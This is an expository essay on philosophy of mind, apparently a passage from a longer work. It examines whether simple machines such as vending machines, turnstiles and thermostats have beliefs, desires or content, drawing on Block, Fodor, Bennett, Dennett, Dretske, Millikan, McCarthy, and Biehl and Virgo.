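Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, argued against the simple version of machine functionalism. An automaton is in exactly one of its table states at a time, but someone at a drinks machine may at the same time want a Coke, believe that the machine is working and have a headache. What they do may depend on the combination. A table can represent one state leading to another, but it cannot represent two states acting together.

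MIT's vending machine is in two states at any moment, such as M2 and I1. If we describe it as one automaton, it needs a state for each of the six combinations and another for when it has shut down. "One quarter received" is then no longer a state of the machine, only something that three of its states have in common. We can keep it as a state by describing two smaller machines that run side by side and exchange signals, one counting drinks and the other counting quarters.

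Block and Fodor suggest the same for organisms. A set of automata running in parallel can be in many states at once, and each psychological state might still be a state of one of them. An algorithm can turn any such set into a single equivalent automaton, but they argue that the two descriptions can't both be the best. The parallel description is more compact. Forty yes-or-no attitudes that vary independently need forty two-state machines, or a single machine with 2⁴⁰ states (more than a trillion).

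Some of their other objections apply even to machines in parallel. One is that the simple theory distinguishes table states too finely. If two people differ only in that one is more likely to say "damn" after stubbing a toe and the other "darn", the theory implies that they have different kinds of pain. A difference in one state also changes the states that lead to it. If a drinks machine keeps the change, so that a dime in S2 produces only a Coke, seven of its eight conditionals still match the original's. But its S2 differs from the original S2 because the output differs, and its S1 differs from the original S1 because a nickel leads to a different state, so the two machines have no states in common.

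A table also lists a finite number of states, whereas a person with no memory limits could believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on without end. One belief can also be part of another. Someone who believes that the machine is working and sells Coke thereby believes that it is working, but automata theory does not define what it would mean for one table state to be part of another.

A less convincing objection relies on grammar. We can say that someone "speaks French" or, to describe what they are doing now, "is speaking French", but we don't say that someone "is desiring a lollipop". Block and Fodor infer that a desire, unlike a table state, is not the sort of state an organism can be in at a moment. They allow that we might give up this everyday distinction, but see no independent reason to do so.

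"What Psychological States Are Not" suggests that mental states resemble computational states, which are any conditions definable in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just emitted a particular symbol. A finite machine can have unlimited computational states and be in several at once. This avoids the objections to equating mental states with table states, but the theory loses most of its content because it no longer specifies which condition is the desire.

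### Too many minds or too few

Block argues that functionalism must err either by attributing minds to things that lack them, which makes it "liberal", or by denying minds to things that have them, which makes it "chauvinist".

To argue that functionalism is too liberal in ascribing mental states, Block imagines a human-looking body with a crowd of tiny men in its head. Each man handles one square of a machine table that describes you. When a card on the wall shows the state for his square and the matching input light comes on, he presses a button and changes the card. In another version, the people of China do the same job by radio for an hour. Either system has your machine table, so functionalism implies that it has your mental states. Block finds this absurd, especially for states that feel like something, such as pain.

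Part 3 of Putnam's hypothesis would exclude systems made of little men, because the little men can feel pain. Block replies with a case in which tiny creatures in spaceships imitate the electrons and protons of ordinary matter, and you eat food made of these ships for years until your body consists of them. Your brain would work as before, and it is hard to believe that you would stop feeling pain, but some readings of Putnam's condition imply that you would. Other functionalists accept that a system made of little men could have mental states. According to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, they say that finding little men inside a valued colleague would be no reason to think the colleague unintelligent, because the little men would make no difference to the colleague's actual or potential behaviour.

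This argument is weaker against theories of desire than against theories of pain. Block concedes that if the little men reproduced the processes a correct scientific psychology describes, the example would cast doubt on theories of what experience is like but not on theories of cognitive states such as desires. He thinks chauvinism is the bigger problem for theories of cognitive states, since a theory built on human psychology would deny those states to Martians who think by other means.

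The difficulty that most directly affects desires is how to specify inputs and outputs. If we specify them only as "input 1", "output 1" and so on, the Moore version of the turnstile and the tit-for-tat strategy have the same table, so an unlocked turnstile is in the same state as a player ready to cooperate. If the player's state were a wish to cooperate, the turnstile would have that wish too. In Block's own example, a rich man takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its credits and debits to match his own mental organisation. Block takes it as certain that this would not give the economy a mind.

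More specific descriptions exclude too much. If the definition mentions nickels and dimes, the one-dollar Coke machine can never be in S2, although its table has the same form. If we describe a person's outputs as movements of arms and legs, we exclude intelligent snakes, and if we describe them as nerve impulses, we exclude anything without nerves. Block mentions elsewhere that the philosopher William Lycan proposed adding human physiology to the theory. That would exclude the little men, but also the Martians. Block claims only that the dilemma shifts the burden of proof, not that it refutes functionalism. That seems right, because he shows that every description proposed so far has failed and gives reasons to expect the next one to fail, but he doesn't prove that none can succeed.

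### Bennett's objection

Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects to the drinks machine even as a toy model of desire. He starts from the principle that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. If S2 were even a crude analogue of a desire for a nickel, the machine would do something in S2 because it "thinks" that this will bring it a nickel. Bennett says it does nothing for that reason, so the most basic feature of wanting is missing.

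The table supports him. In S2 the machine does nothing until a coin arrives. If the coin is a nickel, the machine then emits a Coke, which comes too late to have caused the nickel to arrive. If the coin is a dime, the machine emits a nickel.

MIT's vending machine is a slightly better candidate. After the first quarter it lights up the symbols "25¢", which may well prompt a customer to insert another, so it has an output that tends to bring about what it supposedly wants. But it would light the same symbols in an empty room, and its transition table would be the same even if the sign never prompted anyone to pay.

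A functionalist can reply that Block never said the machine had a desire, and that functionalists define desire by the same connection that Bennett does. They say someone desires a thing if they would do whatever they believed would get it, provided they believed this didn't conflict with their other desires. This reply defends the theory but not the example, because being five cents short of a sale isn't even a small amount of wanting, and adding more states of the same sort wouldn't make it wanting. A desire that works together with a belief also requires both to be present at once, so Block and Fodor's objection still applies.

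Bennett prefers thermostats, which McCarthy also used as an example of machines with beliefs. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing its switch will bring this about, and closes the switch. Here an action leads to the supposed goal. Yet Bennett thinks this description is false too, however instructive it may be. His thermostat, which we would describe as trying to keep the room near 68 degrees, is a two-state machine:

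| State | At 66 degrees or below | Between 66 and 70 | At 70 degrees or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch open | closes | stays open | stays open |
| Switch closed | stays closed | stays closed | opens |

This explains everything the thermostat does, and 68 degrees appears nowhere in it. When a single mechanical account covers the same behaviour as the account in terms of goals, Bennett holds that the mechanical account should prevail. He turns this into a "unity condition". A system's beliefs and goals are genuine only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

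- One account covers the whole class: on each occasion, the system acted because it thought that what it was doing was the way to get a certain kind of goal, *G*.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

A mechanistic generalisation, in Bennett's sense, links inputs of one sensory kind to outputs of one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable settings. No such generalisation covers the hunting of an animal that tracks rabbits by many sights, sounds and smells, and that runs, digs, swims or keeps still as needed. Its inputs are alike in that each is evidence that some movement will lead to food. The account in terms of goals therefore groups facts that a physiologist would have no reason to group, and it supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

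A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue may seem to want them. Bennett expects that most of us would stop saying this if we found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still intend to catch them. Bennett answers that this is plausible only if the creature uses many different clues, in which case it meets his condition. Donald Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its desires when scientists discovered a mechanism. Bennett replies that whether the animal has desires depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it.

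The turnstile fails the condition for the same reason as the thermostat. If its goal is that nobody gets through without paying, we might say that it frees its arms when it thinks someone has paid and otherwise holds them shut to keep people out. This description fits all four entries in its table, but so does a mechanical one, in which a coin frees the arms and the next push locks them again. The slot responds to any disc of the right size and weight, which is a sensory kind.

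A modern ticket gate is harder to judge. Suppose it has separate readers for coins, paper tickets, bank cards and phones, and a button for staff. These inputs have little in common physically, but each is evidence that the passenger may go through. The gate makes only one kind of movement, but Bennett's answer to Peacocke allows that.

He also requires that the mechanisms not have come together by coincidence. He imagines a man who hates about forty cities for forty unrelated reasons. All of them happen to have ward systems of local government, but this doesn't explain any of the hatreds or help us predict the next one. An animal's ways of getting food meet the requirement because evolution preserved them for getting food. A designer's purpose can play the same part, so the gate meets it too, since its designer fitted all the readers to let paying passengers through.

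The gate therefore seems to meet Bennett's condition to some degree, although it is only a latch with five devices attached. Bennett can soften this result. His condition comes in degrees, and only systems that use a great many mechanisms meet it fully. He also presents it as necessary for having goals but not sufficient. A harder problem for him is that the verdict depends on where the gate begins. If we count the readers as part of the surroundings, the controller receives only one kind of signal, "valid", and fails the condition as the turnstile did. This is another form of Block's problem about how to describe inputs.

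The condition doesn't rule out finite-state machines in general. A large machine table can link thousands of different sensory kinds to many kinds of movement, and on Bennett's definition that makes thousands of generalisations. If a whole table counted as one generalisation, the condition would rule out every finite-state machine, since each has a table.

Bennett allows that the drinks machine is a good model of how information can affect later behaviour. A nickel inserted in S1 produces no behaviour at the time, but it changes what the machine will do when the next nickel arrives. Information often works this way in animals, by altering what Bennett calls a "cognitive map" that affects what they do later. He leaves this out of his own account, which pairs inputs directly with outputs, and admits that covering it in those terms would take an astronomical number of conditionals. An internal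 state can capture the same effect with a few table entries. If S2 resembles any mental state, it is closer to a belief that a nickel has come in than to a desire for another one.

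## What an internal state is about

If the drinks machine's state S2 resembles a belief that a nickel has come in, something must make it a state about nickels. Bennett objects that the machine does nothing to get coins, but this does not settle whether S2 is about nickels, since a machine could record something without wanting it.

Listing "nickel" as an input in the machine table doesn't settle what S2 means, because a real coin slot tests for discs of a certain weight, diameter, thickness and metal, and some slugs (worthless discs that fit the slot) pass the test. When a slug puts the machine in S2, the machine makes a mistake if S2 means "a nickel has come in", but not if it means "a nickel or a slug of this kind has come in". If we extended the list to cover everything that puts the machine in S2, it could never make a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the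 logical term for a statement joined by "or".

### The two-bitser

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a vending machine accepting a slug in place of a coin is a very simple case of misrepresentation. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, replied that the case was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Intentionality means being about something. It is derived if it comes from the people who make or use a thing, as an encyclopedia's does, and original if it doesn't come from anything else. Fodor thought human thoughts have original intentionality.

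Dennett's main example against this distinction in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) is a vending machine. He calls its coin tester a "two-bitser", after "two bits", American slang for 25 cents. When someone inserts a US quarter, the tester normally goes into a state Q and accepts the coin.

When the coin tester is used in the United States, its state Q means roughly "a US quarter is here now". The tester errs when a slug puts it in Q or when a genuine quarter doesn't. But nothing in the mechanism marks these cases as errors. Someone who knew how it worked could predict that certain kinds of slugs would put it in Q as reliably as quarters do. According to Dennett, it counts as a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector only because its designers, builders, owners and users all intend it to detect quarters.

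Now someone installs the same tester in a drinks machine in Panama. Quarter-balboas have a different design, but those minted between 1966 and 1984 match US quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and material, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The tester goes into the same physical state for both coins. Dennett holds that this state now means "a quarter-balboa is here now", and that a US quarter has become a kind of slug.

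The first quarter-balboa is a harder case. After ten years of accepting quarters, the tester might be detecting the new coin or mistaking it for an old one. Dennett thinks the answer depends on why the tester is in Panama:

| How the tester is in use | What someone inserts | What the accepting state means | Does the tester err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the US, as a quarter detector | US quarter | US quarter | no |
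| In the US, as a quarter detector | slug or quarter-balboa | US quarter | yes |
| In Panama, chosen because it detects quarter-balboas | quarter-balboa, even the first | quarter-balboa | no |
| In Panama, chosen because it detects quarter-balboas | slug or US quarter | quarter-balboa | yes |
| In Panama by accident, before anyone sees a use for it | quarter-balboa | nothing | no standard applies |

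If the coin tester arrived by accident, its state takes on the new meaning as soon as someone sees that the tester is useful and starts using it. Dennett also imagines a counter that records how many coins the tester has accepted. If the new owners chose the tester to accept quarter-balboas but forgot to reset the counter, Dennett still thinks the first acceptance is correct.

The machine table is the same in every row if we describe the inputs by their physical features, so we need facts about people to tell the rows apart. For Dennett, even these facts can leave the meaning of Q unsettled. Someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and no hidden fact determines which it really is. Even a buyer's decision to use the tester for quarter-balboas needs interpreting, since the buyer may be a fool. Design and use settle what Q means as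 far as anything does, and where they support more than one reading, no deeper fact determines which is correct.

These rules are easy to accept for coin testers, since nobody thinks a tester has an opinion about which coin it received, but applying them to people is controversial.

### From coin testers to people

Dennett asks you to suppose that you want to live in the twenty-fifth century and have to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy, avoid dangers and bargain with other robots. Because you are asleep, the robot makes its own plans, some of which may even work against you. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot, however sophisticated its planning.

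The biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. On this view, natural selection shaped us much as a designer shapes a robot. Dennett concludes that our intentionality, like the robot's, is derived, and that it comes from a process that has no foresight and represents nothing.

"Derived" seems to change its meaning during this argument. The people who built the two-bitser had thoughts about quarters, and its states are about quarters because their thoughts were. Natural selection has no thoughts, so although it explains how we came to have ours, they can't have got their content from it in the same way. A defender of original intentionality could accept everything Dennett says about evolution and still hold that content begins with organisms. Dennett admits that it looks odd to derive something literal from something metaphorical. He replies that natural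 selection favours features for particular reasons without representing those reasons, and that this is enough to give the features functions.

Dennett concludes, more radically, that people's thoughts can be as indeterminate as Q. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have met is methane, but they know no chemistry, so when they come across acetylene they call it glug too. Dennett thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether this is a mistake until they learn enough chemistry to choose a meaning. His opponents, who include Putnam, think there is a fact even if nobody can discover it.

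If Dennett is right, we also have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean, since a difference in our surroundings or history can change their meaning without changing anything inside us.

### Replies from believers in original content

The philosopher John Searle holds that the brain has original intentionality and that a machine doesn't, even if it simulates a brain. On this view, neither the two-bitser nor the robot has original intentionality. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, reports that Margaret Boden finds it peculiar that only the brain should qualify. The notes add that Searle's position may therefore seem unduly anthropocentric. The claim that only brains have content would be more convincing with an account of what brains do that other things can't.

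Fodor proposed a test for error that doesn't rely on purposes. Suppose someone sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Cows can cause the thought "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it whether or not cows did. The thought therefore means "horse", and is an error when a cow causes it.

The test doesn't help with the two-bitser if we consider only the machine's mechanism. The machine accepts a slug because the slug shares certain physical features with a quarter, so any adjustment that stopped it from accepting those features would exclude both. The dependence is one-way only if we also consider the designers, who had quarters in mind. Dennett raises a similar objection about human thought. He thinks Fodor can show that his own thought means "horse", and not "horse or similar-looking animal", only by relying on introspection or appealing to purposes after all.

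The philosopher Ruth Millikan bases content on biological function. For example, a frog's visual signal helped its ancestors survive by leading them to flies, so its function is to signal flies. The signal is wrong when a lead pellet sets it off and the frog snaps at the pellet. Dennett counts Millikan as an ally because she, too, denies that thinkers have privileged access to what they mean. He agrees with looking for functions this way but doubts that it always yields a single answer.

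One difficulty is that evolution can't have prepared anyone to think about vending machines. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, replies that things "quite new under the sun" can have functions in a sense that evolutionary history defines. A turnstile can illustrate how this might work. Suppose it has a set-up mode in which it measures a sample token so that it can later accept tokens like it. If the operator shows it a token for this year's festival, the resulting state is new, but its function is to detect festival tokens because the set-up mode is for producing states that detect tokens like the sample.

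### The coin argument

Even if a state has original content, that content may have no effect. In *Minds, machines, and money*, Dretske (1998) raises this problem by comparing beliefs with coins. A quarter makes a vending machine deliver a drink because of its size, shape and density. Its monetary value depends on facts outside the coin, and a slug with the same physical features would have the same effect.

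According to a popular view, beliefs cause behaviour in much the same way. A brain state is a belief about the weather because of its relations to things outside the head, but it moves the body through its neural properties. The comparison suggests that what someone believes is as irrelevant to what they do as a coin's value is to the machine.

Lockery and Stich illustrate the problem with a man called Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is one there. He also walks there because his muscles contract in response to electrical impulses from his nervous system. If the impulses are enough to explain his movements, it is hard to see what the content of his belief adds to the explanation.

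Dretske responds by distinguishing two kinds of cause, which Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains with a thermostat. When the temperature falls below 68 degrees, the thermostat turns on the heater. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat respond by turning on the heater rather than the washing machine, in this case someone having wired it that way earlier.

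The value of a quarter is part of the structuring explanation of a drinks machine, which explains why the machine was built to respond as it does. The machine delivers a drink for discs of a quarter's size and weight because quarters are worth 25 cents and somebody wanted to be paid. A slug of the same size and weight can also *trigger* a sale, but nobody would have built the machine to accept such discs if all of them had been worthless.

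The value of coins has this influence only through designers who know about it. For beliefs, Dretske needs a process that connects internal states to movements because of what the states are related to, without anyone planning the connection. He argues that learning is such a process.

### How learning could give a state its content

The account, as Ludwig presents it, has four parts:

1. A state *C* indicates a condition if, given *C* and certain fixed background conditions, the probability of that condition is 1. Indication can't be false.
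2. Learning recruits *C* to cause a movement *M* because *C* indicates the condition.
3. *C* then has the function of indicating the condition. It represents the condition, and can do so falsely, because a thing can fail to perform its function.
4. The behaviour we explain by citing a belief is the process of *C* causing *M*, not just the movement *M*.

A desire for some result *R* is the tendency to build a connection between *C* and *M* when *M* leads to *R*. A rat that gets food (*R*) by pressing a bar (*M*) learns to press it when it sees the bar (*C*), and later presses it only if it is hungry.

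Suppose we train a turnstile whose controller has a state H, which occurs when someone inserts a disc of the same size and weight as the coin, and a state L, which occurs with any other disc. At first, the arms unlock at random after either state. Each time they unlock, a cashier examines the disc and presses a button if it is a coin. Pressing the button strengthens the connection between the state that just occurred and the latch. If the cashier doesn't press it, the connection weakens. After a few hundred discs, H releases the arms and L does not.

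Then someone inserts a slug that causes H. On Dretske's account, this is an error, because H came to control the latch by indicating coins, and this time there is no coin. In the ordinary turnstile, the same slug causes an error only by its builders' standards.

Like Tsetlin's automaton, the trained turnstile can learn with a fixed table, provided each connection has finitely many strengths and the controller's state includes those strengths. If the state leaves them out, the smaller table that links H and L to the latch changes during training. On Dretske's account, an internal state has learned content only if learning gives it control of an output because of what it indicates. Tsetlin's automaton learns without meeting this condition. Its state A2 produces action A from the start, so A2 doesn't gain control of the action through learning and, on this account, has no learned content.

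The cashier complicates the example. The button works as a reward only because the designer wired it to strengthen connections, so a critic could say that H's content comes indirectly from the designer. No such designer gave a rat its interest in food, although Dennett would point to natural selection. Dretske told Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment it was created.

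Requiring a probability of 1 is a more serious difficulty. If two of every hundred discs that cause H during training are slugs, the probability of a coin given H is only 0.98. Strictly, H then indicated discs of a certain size and weight, never coins, so entering H in response to a slug later is not an error. Dretske could include the absence of slugs among the background conditions, but he would need a reason other than that we want H to be about coins, or the disjunction problem returns.

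### Objections to the learning account

Fodor objected that content has to become fixed at some point, because error is possible only after learning has finished, and he questioned whether anything marks that point. With the trained turnstile, we would have to choose some disc, perhaps the 200th, after which a slug counts as an error, and any choice looks arbitrary. The objection is awkward for someone who thinks that content is always definite, but it is not decisive, since many real distinctions have vague boundaries.

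Another consequence is that no unlearned state has original content, including whatever state makes a newly hatched cuckoo roll the other eggs out of the nest. Dretske accepted that there are no innate beliefs or concepts. Dennett replied that if trial and error within one life can give a state a natural function, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same.

Ludwig asks us to imagine someone who came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain this person's actions by their reasons, but Dretske's account can't, because the person has no history of learning. Philosophers discuss a similar case called Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by chance. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how he is also a problem for evolutionary accounts of content, because he has no ancestors or learning history.

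The problem is practical for machines, because a factory could copy the trained turnstile's settings into a thousand new ones, which would respond to every disc as the original does. Dretske might say that the copies inherit the original's content because their settings come from its training. He couldn't say this of a turnstile that had the same settings by accident. It is easier to accept that two machines with identical workings can differ in content than to accept that Swampman has no thoughts.

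Ludwig also raises a version of the objection to behaviourism that a belief or desire has no characteristic behaviour of its own. Dretske's account explains why *C* causes the movement it came to cause during learning. If *C* later causes a different movement, its learning history doesn't explain the new connection. If learning instead recruits *C* for a flexible role in combination with other states, it is unclear how a simple reward could train it for that role. The turnstile avoids this problem only because H does just one thing.

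Ludwig's deepest objection is about timing. H has the function of indicating coins only once it has come to control the latch, so that function can't explain why it came to control the latch. It came to do so because it indicated coins during training, before it represented anything. One possible reply is that the content points to these earlier facts, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then mention them directly.

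This objection succeeds against the claim that representational content is itself a cause, but not against the weaker claim that we explain behaviour by the historical and relational facts on which meaning depends. Dretske makes the weaker claim in a 1990 essay quoted by Lalor (1997) in *It Is What You Think*. In the trained turnstile, the historical and relational facts explain why H releases the arms and L doesn't.

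Even so, they explain a pattern, not what happens on a single occasion. Dretske concedes that a state with the same physical properties but no meaning would have the same effect here and now. Lalor thinks this concedes too much. He describes Theo, who wants briquets for his grill and finds a dealer in the phone book. In a community that used the word "briquets" for something else, the same brain processes would lead Theo to buy something else. So what Theo does depends on what his desire is about, provided we describe his behaviour as buying briquets and not as moving his arms. Similarly, a drinks machine *sells* a can when it receives a quarter but only gives one away when it receives a slug. The coin's value is therefore relevant to whether a sale occurs. But the original worry was about whether the can drops, and the coin's value is not relevant to that.

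Colin Allen, whose argument Lalor discusses, uses the example of money differently. A good counterfeit bill buys as much as a genuine one, but if most bills were counterfeit, no bill would buy what it does now. Similarly, slugs work in vending machines because most discs of that size are real coins. If slugs became common enough, owners would install better testers. Content might matter in the same way if a state that lacks its usual content can still have its usual effects only because most such states have that content.

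*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects Dretske's assumption that reasons must be causes to matter. Dretske compares a thermostat that turns on a furnace because the room has cooled with a duke who stands up because the queen has come in. The article notes that Dutch has one word for "because" that fits only the thermostat and another that fits only the duke. The article is right that we sometimes give reasons to make an action understandable, and that a reason can do this without causing anything, though the two Dutch words don't prove that there are two kinds of explanation.

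### The turnstile and the slug

The main positions give these answers when a slug opens each turnstile:

| Position | Ordinary turnstile | Trained turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | an error only by its users' standards | the same |
| Dretske | an error only by its users' standards | an error by the turnstile's own standard, if H indicated coins during training |
| Millikan | an error relative to the function its history gave it | the same, with training as part of that history |
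| Dennett | an error on the best reading of its design and use | the same, and people's errors are of this kind too |

None of these answers settles exactly what the Unlocked state is about. It could be a record that someone has paid or an instruction to let the next person through, and each description fits every entry in the table. Dennett can accept both descriptions. Someone who believes in original content can also accept both for the turnstile, but not for a human ticket collector, because a collector may remember that a passenger has paid and still refuse to let them through.

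## When a machine can be described as having beliefs and goals

We can ask when a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits a machine, and when it is worth using, without settling what the Unlocked state is about. Several researchers have proposed exact answers. Some of these answers allow almost any machine to be described this way, while others try to exclude machines as simple as a turnstile or a thermostat.

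### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it and one goal, that the room should be OK:

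| State | Belief | Message to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | the room is too cold | turn on |
| Middle | the room is OK | none |
| Hot | the room is too hot | turn off |

These beliefs would not fit Bennett's thermostat, whose two states are "switch open" and "switch closed". Its switch may be closed both in a cold room and in a room that has warmed to the middle range, so its state doesn't determine which of the beliefs it has. In McCarthy's version, the thermostat's state depends on the thermometer reading, and whether the heat is on is part of the furnace's state. This agrees with his remark that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on.

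McCarthy writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. The sentences belong to our language, and the machine need not contain them. He doesn't define any single belief. Instead, he gives conditions for judging a whole assignment *B*. An assignment is better to the extent that:

- the beliefs are consistent and include the obvious consequences of some of them
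- new beliefs come from observation or communication, or follow from old ones, and don't change too quickly
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals
- whatever it asserts is among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe a goal that involves lying
- it ascribes no more beliefs than are needed to account for what the machine does

Under the last condition, the thermostat has no belief about who won the battle of Waterloo, and a stone has no beliefs at all.

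On this account, a machine believes *p* if every reasonably good assignment includes *p*. McCarthy expects good assignments to agree with one another, and compares them to solutions of a cryptogram. Two quite different solutions almost never fit the same coded message unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, because more than one assignment fits it. McCarthy offers a second assignment, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it isn't clear which is better. The turnstile's Unlocked state also fits two readings.

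He also concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose the example partly to provoke critics and partly because such a simple case shows what ascribing beliefs involves. He still finds some benefit in it, since the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither was wrong, and the fault turned out to be a stuck valve. A mechanic could reason in the same way about a turnstile that stays shut after someone inserts a coin. If it "thinks" no one has paid, the fault is in the slot, and if it "knows" someone has, the fault is in the latch.

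Describing a machine as having beliefs and goals becomes more useful as the machine gets larger. When a time-sharing computer, which divides its time among many users, won't run someone's program, the system may believe that the user's quota is exhausted or that the program has just run. McCarthy notes that a repairer can often test guesses about these beliefs with little knowledge of how the system works inside.

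### The intentional stance

For Dennett, usefulness of this kind is what matters. He distinguishes the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, in which we predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. (A third, the design stance, relies on what the thing was built to do.)

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws give the path directly. A computer that plays the board game Go is at the other extreme. Its mechanical description may be a huge list of numbers that look arbitrary, whereas "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a good deal of its play. Dennett calls the thermostat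 the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

The turnstile is also a borderline case. Anyone who has its transition table can predict everything it does, so the intentional stance adds nothing for them. But a visitor who has never seen a turnstile may find it useful to think that it wants money before it will let anyone in. The stance's usefulness therefore depends on what the observer already knows, and we have to specify that before we can apply Dennett's test.

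### Interpreting states as probabilities

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) test for consistency instead of usefulness. They assume we know the machine's table and ask whether we can assign beliefs to its states so that the beliefs change as a rational agent's would and the outputs are the best ones given those beliefs.

Their test uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which the decision maker can't observe the state of the world directly and gets only clues about it. Each action earns a reward that depends on the hidden state, and may also change that state. The decision maker tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A doctor who treats a patient without being sure of the illness faces this kind of problem. The best action depends only on how probable each hidden state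 is, given the clues so far.

The test has five steps:

1. Describe the machine as a stochastic Moore machine. In state *m* it gives the output ω(*m*), and on input *i* it moves to state *m*′ with probability μ(*m*′ | *i*, *m*).
2. Choose a set of hidden states and a model κ. If the world is in hidden state *h* and the machine's output is *a*, then κ(*h*′, *i* | *h*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to *h*′ and the machine receives input *i*.
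3. Choose a map ψ that assigns a belief to each state of the machine. The number ψ(*h* | *m*) is the probability that the machine, in state *m*, gives to hidden state *h*.
4. Check that beliefs change as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, requires. Whenever input *i* can take the machine from *m* to *m*′, we need

   ψ(*h*′ | *m*′) = Σₕ κ(*h*′, *i* | *h*, ω(*m*)) ψ(*h* | *m*) ÷ *P*(*i*)

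   where *P*(*i*) is the probability that the model and the belief in *m* give to *i*. If *P*(*i*) is zero, anything may follow.
5. Choose a reward for each pair of hidden state and output, and check that ω(*m*) is always the best action for the belief ψ(*m*).

If all this succeeds, Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with the decision problem an agent.

The Moore version of the turnstile, which outputs "hold" in Locked and "free" in Unlocked, can pass the test. The hidden states are "a passage is owed" and "no passage is owed". In the model, a coin or a push arrives at each step with equal probability. A passage is owed after a coin, and none is owed after a push. We map Unlocked to certainty that a passage is owed and Locked to certainty that none is. Step 4 holds because the latest input alone determines whether a passage is owed. For step 5, suppose "free" earns 1 point when a passage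 is owed and loses 1 when none is, while "hold" always earns 0. The best output is then "free" in Unlocked and "hold" in Locked, as in the table.

Such beliefs can be consistent but false. If someone inserts a slug instead of a coin, the turnstile moves to Unlocked, and under this interpretation it is certain that a passage is owed when none is. The machine still passes the test because Biehl and Virgo compare it only with the model we chose, not with its real surroundings. The rewards also exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

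The turnstile passed easily because the hidden states are copies of its own states. The same construction works for any deterministic Moore machine. We suppose that the world contains an exact copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, and we reward the machine for giving the output that corresponds to the copy's state. So every such machine passes the test unless we restrict which models and rewards are allowed.

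This requirement does exclude some machines with random transitions. In a turnstile with a worn latch, a coin sometimes releases the arms and sometimes doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives a single belief after a coin, so both resulting states must have the same belief and therefore the same best output. But one outputs "free" and the other "hold". The worn turnstile therefore can't be described as having beliefs and goals under any model that allows a coin to arrive while the arms are locked.

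### A belief that two states can't hold

A deterministic machine can also fail to qualify as having beliefs and goals if we fix the model in advance. Suppose a visitor is honest with probability 0.5, and their honesty does not change. At each step, the turnstile's sensor clicks with probability 0.9 if the visitor is honest and 0.1 if not; otherwise it stays silent. The turnstile unlocks after a click and locks after a silence.

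It is easiest to follow the odds, the probability that the visitor is honest divided by the probability that they aren't. Each click multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9:

| Clicks in a row | Odds | Probability that the visitor is honest | Turnstile's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Locked |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | Unlocked |
| 2 | 81 | 0.988 | Unlocked |
| 3 | 729 | 0.999 | Unlocked |

The Unlocked state must represent a probability of 0.9 after one click and 0.988 after two. It can't represent both, so under this model the two-state turnstile doesn't hold the right beliefs. Adding more states would only postpone the failure, because every further click requires a new probability, just as a turnstile that credits every coin needs a new state for each further coin. A finite machine could approximate these probabilities, but Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact updating. The machine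 in their worked example is not a finite-state machine, because its state can be any number from 0 to 1.

The failure depends on the model as much as on the machine. Suppose instead that a new visitor arrives at every step, that each visitor is honest with probability 0.5, and that the click or silence is about the new visitor. The probability that this visitor is honest is then 0.9 after a click and 0.1 after a silence, regardless of earlier clicks, and the same two-state turnstile can be described as having exactly these beliefs.

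### Every good regulator has a model

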